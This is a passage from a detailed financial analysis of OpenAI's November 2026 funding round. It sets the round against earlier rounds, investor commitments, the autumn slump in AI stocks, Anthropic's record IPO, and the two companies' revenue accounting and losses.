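| Closed March 2026 | $122 billion | $730 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| November 2026, so far | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | $1.26 trillion | 0.9% |

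OpenAI's October 2024 round raised $6.6 billion, then the largest venture capital deal ever, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI closes record US$6.6b raising, hits US$157b valuation*. Two years later, a first close of $11 billion is a disappointment, mainly because the March 2026 round was so large. That round makes up two-thirds of the $181.2 billion in equity that OpenAI had raised by July 2026, according to Rolfes's *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion* (2026), an analyst note from the data company PitchBook.

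This round is the smallest of the four relative to the company's size. OpenAI sold roughly a seventh of itself in each of the two large rounds, while a full $20 billion round would now dilute its owners by only 1.6%. To sell a seventh of the company at November's price, OpenAI would have to raise about $208 billion.

### An up round by almost half

The share price still rose. The new pre-money valuation compares with March's post-money valuation as follows:

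1,250 ÷ 852 = 1.47, a rise of 47%.

If the $1.25 trillion already includes the new money, subtracting it leaves $1.239 trillion for the first close alone or $1.23 trillion for a full round. The rise is then 45% or 44%, so this is an up round whether or not the figure includes the new money.

Comparing with March's pre-money valuation of $730 billion would overstate the rise, at 71%. That valuation excludes the $122 billion of new money raised in March, which increased OpenAI's valuation but not its share price. SoftBank, for example, bought $30 billion of shares in that round. At November's price they are worth about $44 billion, 47% more than it paid. A 71% rise would make them worth $51 billion.

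The exact rise in the share price depends on how OpenAI counts its shares. The $852 billion includes $35 billion of shares that Amazon had agreed to buy later, on certain conditions. If OpenAI left these unissued shares out when it calculated the $1.25 trillion, the earlier figure to compare it with is $817 billion, and the share price rose by 53%. New shares for staff reduce the rise, but at $2.6 billion in the third quarter they make little difference.

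OpenAI's valuation had risen faster between earlier rounds. The pre-money valuation of March 2025 was 66% above the post-money valuation set six months before, a rise of roughly 9% a month. The pre-money valuation of February 2026 was 143% above the post-money valuation set eleven months before, or roughly 8% a month. From February to October 2026, the valuation rose 5% a month.

Investors also paid less for each dollar of revenue than they had in March. In July, Rolfes put the March valuation at 34.1 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was then about $25 billion. By November the multiple had fallen to 25, because revenue had doubled while the share price rose by about half. Investors may therefore have become more careful even though the share price rose.

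The price was nevertheless higher than OpenAI's advisers had expected from the stock market. According to Rolfes, they reportedly told management in June that the company could list in 2026 at less than $1 trillion or wait until 2027 to get the full trillion. In November, private investors bought shares at a valuation 25% above $1 trillion. But they bought less than 1% of the company, and a large IPO would need many more buyers at that price.

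### What investors promised in March, and what they paid

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion from three investors: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. In its announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI said it expected more financial investors to join. By 31 March it had another $12 billion from further institutions and from individuals who bought through banks, according to Durán's *OpenAI raises record USD122b with USD3b from individual investors via banks*. The individuals, a new source of money for OpenAI, supplied just over $3 billion, about a quarter of the $12 billion.

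The first $110 billion of OpenAI's March round was only what three companies had already agreed to invest, and OpenAI had told the public to expect more. The business news site Verdict calls that amount the original target, but the round's growth to $122 billion is weaker evidence than this suggests that OpenAI usually beats its targets.

SoftBank had the simplest terms of the three. It agreed to pay $10 billion on each of 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026, at the $730 billion pre-money valuation and subject only to customary closing conditions, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It borrowed all of the first two payments under a bridge loan agreement, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). To fund the third, it sold bonds in September. The sale raised $11.1 billion, a world record for high-yield corporate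 bonds, according to Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026). Such bonds pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. After the third payment, SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI in total and owned about 13% of it, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

SoftBank's October payment was almost as large as OpenAI's whole first close five weeks later. If SoftBank took part in that close, as Reuters' sources said, it paid 47% more per share than it had on 1 October.

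According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the SEC, Amazon had to buy $15 billion of OpenAI shares on 31 March 2026, subject to closing conditions. It must buy another $35 billion once OpenAI either meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States. The agreement lapses if neither happens and Amazon has not invested the money by the end of 2028.

The public version of the agreement omits some confidential terms, and the filing does not specify the milestones. Before the deal, three people involved said the money could depend on artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches human abilities, according to a February report on The Information's *Softbank* page. Amazon said in its press release that it would invest the $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". In May, Amazon's disclosures still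 tied the remaining shares to the milestones or a listing, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). OpenAI has since put off its listing to 2027.

Amazon may also buy some or all of these shares sooner, at the March price. At November's price they would be worth about $51 billion, so Amazon has a good reason to buy them even if it doesn't have to. But it has little reason to hurry, because it can normally wait until the end of 2028.

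Nvidia's $30 billion is harder to trace because OpenAI's announcement gives no payment dates. Bloomberg wrote on 1 April that Nvidia and SoftBank had each "put in" $30 billion, but SoftBank had paid only a third of its share by then, so Nvidia may not have paid in full either.

| Investor in the March 2026 round | Committed | When the money was due | Paid by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion on 31 March 2026; $35 billion after a milestone or US listing | Probably $15 billion, or more if Amazon bought early |
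| Nvidia | $30 billion | Unclear | Up to $30 billion |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | Three instalments, the last on 1 October 2026 | $30 billion |
| All others | $12 billion | Probably at the close | Probably $12 billion |
| Total | $122 billion | | $57 billion to $87 billion |

By late 2026, OpenAI had probably received between 47% and 71% of the $122 billion from its March round, unless Amazon bought early. At the first close, it received an initial $15 billion from Amazon, an initial $10 billion from SoftBank and $12 billion from other investors, which makes $37 billion plus whatever Nvidia paid then. November's $11 billion was also cash paid at a first close, so it is better compared with that amount than with the full $122 billion.

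OpenAI's 2025 round also included conditional money, which the company collected. SoftBank could have cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had failed to restructure by the end of the year, according to Ghaffary's *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (2025). OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

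### Suppliers' money and financial investors' money

Like the Emirati investors in the new round, Amazon and Nvidia can profit from more than their OpenAI shares, because they also sell the company compute. Alongside their investments, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's Trainium chips and announced plans to use five gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Gigawatts here measure the size of the data centres by their electrical power.

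No chip or cloud supplier is known to have joined the November round. *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources named only investment firms, SoftBank and a group from the United Arab Emirates. The $11 billion is therefore more fairly compared with the part of the March money that came from financial investors.

Without Amazon's $50 billion and Nvidia's $30 billion, $42 billion of the March round remains. Microsoft, another large supplier of cloud computing to OpenAI, provided some of this but has not disclosed how much. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together provided exactly $110 billion, so Microsoft's money must be part of the other $12 billion. Individuals provided more than $3 billion of that, which leaves less than $9 billion for Microsoft and the 24 other institutions that OpenAI named. Microsoft's share was probably well below $9 billion.

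SoftBank partly fits both groups. It invests through a fund and profits if the shares rise, but OpenAI also lists it as a data centre partner. Financial investors provided between $33 billion and $42 billion in March if SoftBank is counted among them, and between $3 billion and $12 billion if it is not. The upper end of each range is probably closer to the truth, because the lower end is correct only if Microsoft supplied everything that individuals did not.

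| Part of the March 2026 round | Amount | $11 billion as a share of it | $20 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commitments | $122 billion | 9% | 16% |
| Without Amazon's conditional money | $87 billion | 13% | 23% |
| Without Amazon and Nvidia | Up to $42 billion | At least 26% | At least 48% |
| Without Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank | Up to $12 billion | At least 92% | At least 167% |

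The $42 billion from March is the fairest comparison, because SoftBank is reportedly part of both rounds. OpenAI has so far raised about a quarter of that amount, and would reach about half if the round filled. This is still a steep drop, but far less steep than the drop from $122 billion.

Most of the $42 billion was SoftBank's, however. To compare the rounds without SoftBank, one would set the $12 billion from other investors against the $11 billion minus SoftBank's part, but nobody has reported how large that part was. Sources also differ on whether SoftBank had paid by 6 November. Reuters' two investors said it took part in the $11 billion. Bloomberg's sources, in the version of the story that 杨 summarises, named Coatue and the American fund manager T. Rowe Price in the first close and listed SoftBank among the round's other investors. If SoftBank has not yet paid, other investors supplied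 nearly as much in November as in March, at a much higher price.

The $11 billion first close in November 2026 was about as much as OpenAI's smaller investors contributed in each of two earlier rounds. The 2025 round reached $41 billion, of which $11 billion came from investors other than SoftBank, according to TechInformed's *SoftBank closes $41B OpenAI investment as Stargate buildout expands*. In March 2026, investors other than the three largest supplied $12 billion. The rest of each round came from one or more investments of at least $30 billion. To reach $30 billion without an investment of that size, OpenAI would have needed about two and a half times what its smaller investors provided in March.

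This comparison may make the November round look stronger than it was. In March, OpenAI already had $110 billion when the other investors joined, so the $12 billion may reflect how many shares it wanted to sell, and demand could have been higher. In November, it wanted to sell more shares than investors bought. The new round also seems to have attracted few new investors. Of the seven that reporters have named, only Founders Fund is missing from OpenAI's list of backers in March.

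The lack of another very large investment doesn't necessarily mean that the largest backers lost confidence. SoftBank had just sold a record amount of high-yield bonds to pay its last instalment, and another $30 billion would probably have required much more borrowing. Amazon had even less reason to join if it still had $35 billion of shares left to buy at the March price, since similar shares in the new round cost 47% more.

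## Did investors cool on AI companies in general?

AI shares fell sharply in October and November 2026, while OpenAI was trying to fill its round. If investors were retreating from the whole sector, the shortfall is weak evidence about OpenAI itself. The best test is Anthropic's IPO, which took place during the slump and still brought the company about eight times as much as OpenAI raised in its first close.

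### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite fell 7.8% between its record on 6 October and OpenAI's deadline on 30 October, amid weak results at Google, Amazon and Intel. Intel's shares were down more than 25% after the opening bell that day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

The worst day came on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Democrats had won a sweeping victory and voters had backed limits on data centres. The Nasdaq fell 5.52%, its biggest drop in 19 months, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). That put it in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. Nvidia lost 9.26%, and two other chipmakers, AMD and Micron, each lost more than 17%.

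Investors expected more regulation and closer oversight by Congress, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028, Reuters reported. This would hurt data-centre suppliers most, and their shares fell furthest. Shares in Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent), which have other large businesses, were down only 2% to 2.5% during the session.

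Investors already doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the spending on it, and they were also worried about the rise in US interest rates in late summer. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive for companies that build data centres, and they reduce today's value of profits expected far in the future. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth $68 today at an interest rate of 4%, but only $61 at 5%. This matters a great deal for companies like OpenAI, whose profits are all in the future.

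The strain was greatest at CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing power and rely heavily on outside financing. Their shares had lost at least half their value since 6 October. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record.

### Which of OpenAI's setbacks the slump can explain

OpenAI cut its price on 22 October and its target on 30 October, so the election results came too late to cause either cut. Some investors may have expected a Democratic victory and sold early, but the big fall on 5 November suggests that most had not. The October sell-off better explains the lower target, since investors reduced their commitments during it. It explains the lower price less well, because Intel's collapse and the 2.9% fall in the Nasdaq both came eight days after the price cut.

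The slump after the elections could explain why OpenAI then struggled to find the other $9 billion, but it did not stop the first close. Investors paid on 6 November, the day after the Nasdaq's worst session in 19 months, at a price OpenAI had set two weeks earlier. Some may have been bound by contract, but those who were free to withdraw showed confidence in OpenAI by paying.

### A partial recovery

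Share prices kept falling until the third week of November. The blogger Mark (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their worst beating in years* that the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell on every trading day of the week to 20 November. The next week was Wall Street's best in more than a year, according to Troise (2026) in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*. But the rebound had recovered only a little of the month's losses, and the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November in 18 years, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

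| Close | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November | 24,129.50 | 7,298.34 |
| 1 December | 24,800.05 | 7,404.20 |
| 4 December | 24,186.78 | 7,297.07 |

The figures for December come from two Xinhua reports, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) and *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Both indexes rose at the start of December but ended the week almost exactly where they had begun it, so by 4 December they had still not recovered most of November's losses.

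A Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets helped cause the fall on 4 December. SoftBank's shares swung from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in Tokyo, partly because of that report, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Nvidia also had problems, including a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts. But an hour before the close, more shares in the S&P 500 were rising than falling, so investors were selling AI stocks rather than the whole market.

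The sector's problems are hard to separate from OpenAI's because OpenAI is a large customer for chips and data centres, so doubts about its revenue lower the share prices of its suppliers and backers. Some of the general caution about AI may be caution about OpenAI in particular.

### How much Anthropic raised

Some investors also lowered their expectations for Anthropic before its IPO. They had expected a valuation of around $2 trillion, but by early November they were talking about $1.5 trillion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target*. Anthropic then proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That range implied a valuation of about $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion.

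On 18 November, Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 per share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Investors paid 6% more than the top of the proposed price range in a week when the whole market was falling.

Reports of the sum raised range from $81 billion to more than $100 billion because they count different things. Anthropic (2026) gave the full figures in its announcement of the closing on 20 November:

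| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Shares first offered to the public | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares under the banks' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| **IPO in total** | **1,127 million** | **$93.5 billion** |
| Private sale to seven technology companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| **Both sales together** | **1,440 million** | **$119.5 billion** |

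The $81.3 billion figure for Anthropic's IPO was correct on the first day of trading, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported it as a record. The banks running the sale then used their right to buy 15% more shares, which raised the IPO total to $93.5 billion. A total above $100 billion is correct only if it includes the private sale.

Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of the shares in Anthropic's IPO, leaving $91.6 billion for the company. Including the private sale, Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before fees.

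Anthropic's IPO was the largest ever. The previous record holder, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, raised about $75 billion in June, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Reuters puts SpaceX's total at $85.7 billion, which probably includes money from extra shares of the same kind. Anthropic raised more than either figure.

The price was also well above that of Anthropic's last private round, which valued the company at $965 billion in May, including the money raised in that round. If the $1.5 trillion includes the $117.6 billion of new money, as IPO valuations normally do, the business was worth about $1.38 trillion without it, up 43% in six months. Investors had scaled back their hopes for AI companies since September, but they were still paying far more than in the spring.

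### How Anthropic's shares have traded

Anthropic's shares rose on the first day, fell below the IPO price within a week and then reached new highs.

| Date | Price | Compared with the IPO price | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, IPO price | $83.00 | – | $1.50 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 34% above | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% above | $1.75 trillion |
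| 25 November, low | $73.85 | 11% below | $1.33 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | 28% above | $1.92 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | 46% above | $2.18 trillion |
| 4 December, early trading | $114.44 | 38% above | $2.06 trillion |

The 19 November prices come from ABC News, and the 30 November close comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The low and the record close come from 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), a Chinese report on the rebound, and the last price comes from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

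The values in the table are "fully diluted", so they count both existing shares and shares that staff and others may still receive. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a much lower value for the first day, probably because it leaves out those future shares. Private valuations like OpenAI's are usually fully diluted, so the higher figures are better for comparison.

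The early fall in Anthropic's shares was not unusual for a large IPO. SpaceX's shares fell below their offer price after about a month, and Facebook's did so on their second day of trading in 2012, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. One fund manager told Reuters on 24 November that Anthropic probably "came in overpriced". Nine days later the shares closed 46% above the IPO price.

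The rebound is weaker evidence of investors' enthusiasm than it looks. Anthropic's IPO covered only about 6% of the fully diluted shares, and with so few available to trade, modest buying can move the price a long way. Some of the buyers were also index funds, which must buy what their index contains whatever they think of the company. The index provider MSCI was due to add Anthropic at the close on 30 November, the day the shares rose 16%. More such buying is likely around 21 December, when Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026).

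The IPO itself is stronger evidence, because investors put up $93.5 billion at a known price, in a falling market, before they could see how the shares would trade.

### What a listed rival changes for OpenAI

Investors in a private company normally have to judge its price from figures the company chooses to share, while a company going public must publish audited accounts. Anthropic filed its IPO documents in the last week of October, according to Kommersant, while OpenAI's investors were still deciding. Pritchard (2026) points out in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* that those investors could now compare OpenAI's figures with those of its closest rival.

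On 24 November, with its shares just below $83, Anthropic was worth roughly 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to the Reuters report that Dina relays. OpenAI's multiple of 25 is not comparable because it is based on annualised revenue.

OpenAI's sales over 12 months can be estimated. It had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, which Kommersant describes as growth of about 18%, so the first quarter brought in about $5.7 billion. The last quarter of 2025 probably brought in between $3.3 billion, the average for that year, and $5.7 billion. The total is then $26 billion to $28 billion, and

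$1,250 billion ÷ $26 to $28 billion = about 45 to 48 times sales.

In late November, OpenAI was therefore somewhat more expensive than Anthropic by this measure. It was also growing more slowly, at least in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled to $11.6 billion. An investor free to choose between the two had good reason to prefer Anthropic.

Anthropic's shares also have the advantage that their new owners can generally sell them on any trading day. Investors in OpenAI will probably have to wait to sell until its own IPO, planned for the first half of 2027, and perhaps for some months afterwards. Investors usually want a lower price in return for waiting. If they wanted 15% off, for example, they would pay only about $1.06 trillion for a company they expected to be worth $1.25 trillion on the stock exchange. OpenAI may have offset some of this discount by attaching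 special rights to the new shares, but the terms are not public.

If it holds, Anthropic's high share price could also help OpenAI fill its round. By 3 December, Anthropic's shares had risen to about 58 times past sales, which made OpenAI look cheap by comparison.

OpenAI's price is fixed while Anthropic's changes every day, which gives investors a reason to wait. They can still invest in OpenAI at a $1.25 trillion valuation if AI shares rise before the round closes, and stay out if AI shares fall. They lose little by waiting unless they expect the round to fill up, which it has not done so far.

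Landymore reports that an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". This is only one person's view, but an OpenAI shareholder has no obvious reason to criticize the company. Another investor told the newspaper that the "air has come out of the bubble", which points to a decline across the sector instead. Both may be right, since a publicly traded alternative to OpenAI matters more when investors are cautious.

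### Money was still available

Like OpenAI's round, Anthropic's private sale was limited to a few chosen buyers, so in that respect it is a closer comparison than the IPO. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC together bought $26 billion of shares, which is more than OpenAI's reduced target. The sale came less than two weeks after OpenAI's first close.

These companies make chips or sell cloud computing, so they can gain from Anthropic's growth as Amazon and Nvidia can from OpenAI's. They also bought at a price that public investors had just agreed to pay. The sale is therefore poor evidence of what a purely financial investor would pay for a private AI company. It does show large technology companies were still willing to put billions into frontier AI in November. It is not known whether OpenAI asked any of them to join its round.

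Other large deals of 2026 came too early to show how investors felt in November. SpaceX listed in June, the memory chipmaker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in New York in July, and SoftBank sold its record bonds in September, all before AI shares began to fall. Reuters reported that higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller data-centre companies to raise money. Investors seem to have become more selective, favouring companies whose growth they trusted over those that depended on continued borrowing.

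Anthropic's success does not prove that OpenAI could have raised a similar sum. An IPO can draw on index funds, pension funds and small savers, many of whom cannot or will not buy shares in a private company. Anthropic may also have taken some of the money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, because large investors often limit how much they put into one industry.

Still, the $9 billion OpenAI is seeking is less than 8% of what investors paid for Anthropic's shares, so a general shortage of money for AI can't explain why OpenAI hasn't raised it. The slump probably made investors more demanding, and OpenAI then had to compete with a rival that was growing faster, had published its accounts and offered shares that were easier to sell.

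## What did investors doubt about OpenAI in particular?

On 8 October 2026, while OpenAI was still asking for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, the Financial Times reported that its annualised revenue was close to $50 billion. Nine days earlier, Axios had put the figure near $70 billion. Investors also complained about OpenAI's losses and its opaque accounts, and they could see that Anthropic was earning more from businesses. These doubts were specific to OpenAI, so they could explain why its round stalled while Anthropic's share sale succeeded.

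### How $70 billion became $50 billion

In mid-August, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, roughly double its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the figure had risen by more than 20% in July alone, according to 鲍 in *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*. Annualised revenue near $70 billion therefore seemed plausible when Mills (2026) reported it for Axios in *Scoop*, along with growth of more than 70% since the start of the third quarter.

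| Date (2026) | Reported by | Annualised revenue | What the figure counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August | Bloomberg | Above $40 billion | OpenAI's revenue plus income from Microsoft's sales of its models, which had ended around April |
| 29 September | Axios | Near $70 billion | An estimate, apparently meant to match Anthropic's way of counting |
| 8 October | Financial Times | Near $50 billion | OpenAI's own count at the end of September |

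*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic account differently for sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of such sales, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story. At 16%, the same sale would add $100 to revenue under Anthropic's method and $84 under OpenAI's, although the AI company keeps $84 either way. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on whether the AI company or the cloud provider controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering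 the product.

This difference alone is too small to explain a gap of $20 billion. About half of Anthropic's revenue last year came through partners, so counting only its own share would have lowered the total by about 8%. Going from $50 billion to $70 billion is a 40% increase, which would require partners to be selling around $20 billion a year of OpenAI's services that OpenAI did not count at all.

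The Information had another explanation, which Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, relays. Friar had told investors that annualised revenue grew 70% from the end of June to the end of September, and one investor used this to estimate the new total. The arithmetic suggests what may have gone wrong:

$50 billion ÷ 1.7 = $29 billion, while $70 billion ÷ 1.7 = $41 billion.

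OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of June was therefore about $29 billion by its own count. The investor may instead have applied the 70% to the $40 billion reported in August, which already included six weeks of the quarter's growth and the income from Microsoft. This guess would also fit the Financial Times' explanation that investors were trying to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's, since the August total included some partner sales.

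Sources disagree about whether OpenAI misled anyone. Landymore writes that the company told investors the higher figure, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it at an investor event. A source told CNN that the $70 billion did not come from OpenAI. According to The Information, OpenAI did not dispute the earlier figures. OpenAI thus left an inflated number uncorrected in public for nine days while negotiating a price, which gave investors some reason to distrust it even if the mistake was theirs.

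Even at the lower figure of $50 billion, OpenAI's business grew, and that figure fits its actual third-quarter revenue of $10 billion well. If annualized revenue rose steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion over three months, or about 19% a month, monthly revenue would have been roughly $2.9 billion, $3.5 billion and $4.2 billion. That adds up to $10.6 billion, which is slightly too high but close. At $70 billion, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion. July and August would then have averaged $2.1 billion, less than an average month in the second quarter, which contradicts the rapid growth in July.

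For investors who had believed the $70 billion figure, the correction still meant that OpenAI would have cost 28 times its annualised revenue at a $1.4 trillion valuation, instead of 20. On 9 October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. Investors who accepted that forecast could treat the earlier figure as three months premature, but they would be paying in October for growth that had not happened yet.

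### Losses beside Anthropic's

OpenAI's operating loss of $13.5 billion from July to September was larger than Anthropic's operating losses over its entire lifetime, according to the Financial Times, as quoted by The News International. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was $567 million. Both quarterly figures include the cost of staff shares, so they are broadly comparable.

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
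|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss, including staff shares | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | 3 cents |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

Anthropic's adjusted profit in the table is 15% of its revenue. The adjusted rows are slightly less comparable because Anthropic excludes more than the expense of staff shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also excludes $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Those charges used no cash in the quarter, and without them Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion even after deducting the expense of staff shares.

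OpenAI's operating result was about $13 billion worse than Anthropic's on either measure. Its revenue was $7 billion lower, and its operating expenses were $23.5 billion, compared with Anthropic's $17.5 billion. OpenAI's loss was 24 times Anthropic's, but that ratio means little because Anthropic's loss was close to zero, and a small change in its costs would have made the ratio 10 or 100.

The accounting for partner sales hardly affects this comparison. If Anthropic counted only its own share of those sales, its revenue and costs would fall by the same amount, leaving its operating loss unchanged.

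The comparison looks very different using net losses. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of it came from its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When a company's value rises, these notes become more valuable to their holders, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Operating loss is therefore a better measure of what each business costs to run.

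OpenAI's losses are at least growing more slowly than its revenue. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and the adjusted loss by $0.8 billion, so adjusted costs must have risen by $4.1 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra cost, compared with an average of $2.51 of cost per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, which is why the margin could improve while the loss grew. To reduce the loss, OpenAI would have to bring the extra cost below $1 per extra dollar of revenue.

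Anthropic has cost problems too. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost money in the third, partly because it spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term agreements, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It had also committed to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on compute and infrastructure. An investor worried about the cost of AI could find reasons to avoid either company, but Anthropic had made an operating profit in at least one quarter.

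### What investors could see

According to Landymore, the Financial Times found that investors were frustrated with OpenAI's opaque finances and worried about how fast it burned cash. The investors are unnamed, and it is not clear how many shared the frustration or which figures they had asked for. OpenAI does give investors more information than it gives the public. For example, the documents behind the October revenue story were meant for its financial backers.

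But the timetable supports the complaint. OpenAI presented its third-quarter results to investors on Tuesday 10 November, according to Dina. That was 11 days after its deadline for commitments and four days after the money for the first close arrived. Investors in the new round may have seen the results earlier, as buyers of private shares often can. Any who had not would have invested at a price of $1.25 trillion without knowing the latest quarterly loss. Anthropic published its results for the same quarter on 2 November, more than two weeks before it set its IPO price.

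OpenAI also describes its growth in a way that is hard to assess. Friar said annualised revenue had risen by 70%, which was of little use to anyone who did not know the starting figure, and at least one investor seems to have guessed it wrongly. Mills points out that investors in listed companies prefer actual revenue to annualised figures, which suit young start-ups better. Until OpenAI publishes accounts showing actual revenue for its own IPO, a cautious investor can reasonably ask for a lower price to cover the risk of an unpleasant surprise.

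The timing also helps to separate the doubts. The revenue correction came on 8 October, before OpenAI cut either its price or its target, so it could have contributed to both cuts. But it did not immediately lower the price, because Reuters reported on 19 October that OpenAI was still seeking a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. Investors officially learned of the third-quarter loss only after the first close, so it explains the October shortfall less well than OpenAI's difficulty raising more money since then. However, the second quarter's adjusted loss, $10.1 billion, had been almost as large.

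### The contest for business customers

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter. Anthropic had won over businesses with its coding tools and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, while OpenAI had concentrated on consumers. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) describes OpenAI as rushing to increase revenue to keep up.

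Businesses matter so much because they can pay for AI by the amount they use, and a large company may run agents all day, while a consumer with a monthly subscription pays the same however much the service improves. OpenAI responded by promoting its own coding tool and agents and cutting the prices of some models. On 13 August it appointed a new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, formerly of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Rajic's predecessor had left after about eight months, according to 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026).

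The effort seems to be working. According to 金融界, Brockman said in early November that OpenAI's business revenue had doubled during the third quarter and now made up more than half of total revenue.

If business revenue is just over half of OpenAI's $50 billion a year, it doubled from about $12.5 billion to $25 billion, and the rest of OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half. OpenAI's total quarterly revenue grew by almost 50%, slightly faster than Anthropic's 47%, so Anthropic no longer had the large lead in growth it had in the second quarter.

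When two companies grow by the same percentage, the smaller one falls further behind in dollars. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in quarterly revenue widened from $4.9 billion to $7 billion. Part of that lead comes from how Anthropic counts partner sales, but reducing its third-quarter revenue by 8% to adjust for this would remove only about $1.4 billion.

Price cuts are expensive for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic estimated in its filing that its price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. A long price war would be harder for OpenAI to afford, since it already spends more than it earns. But the Financial Times considered it "too soon to say" that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, because Anthropic had only recently overtaken it.

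### OpenAI's reply and the growth it promises

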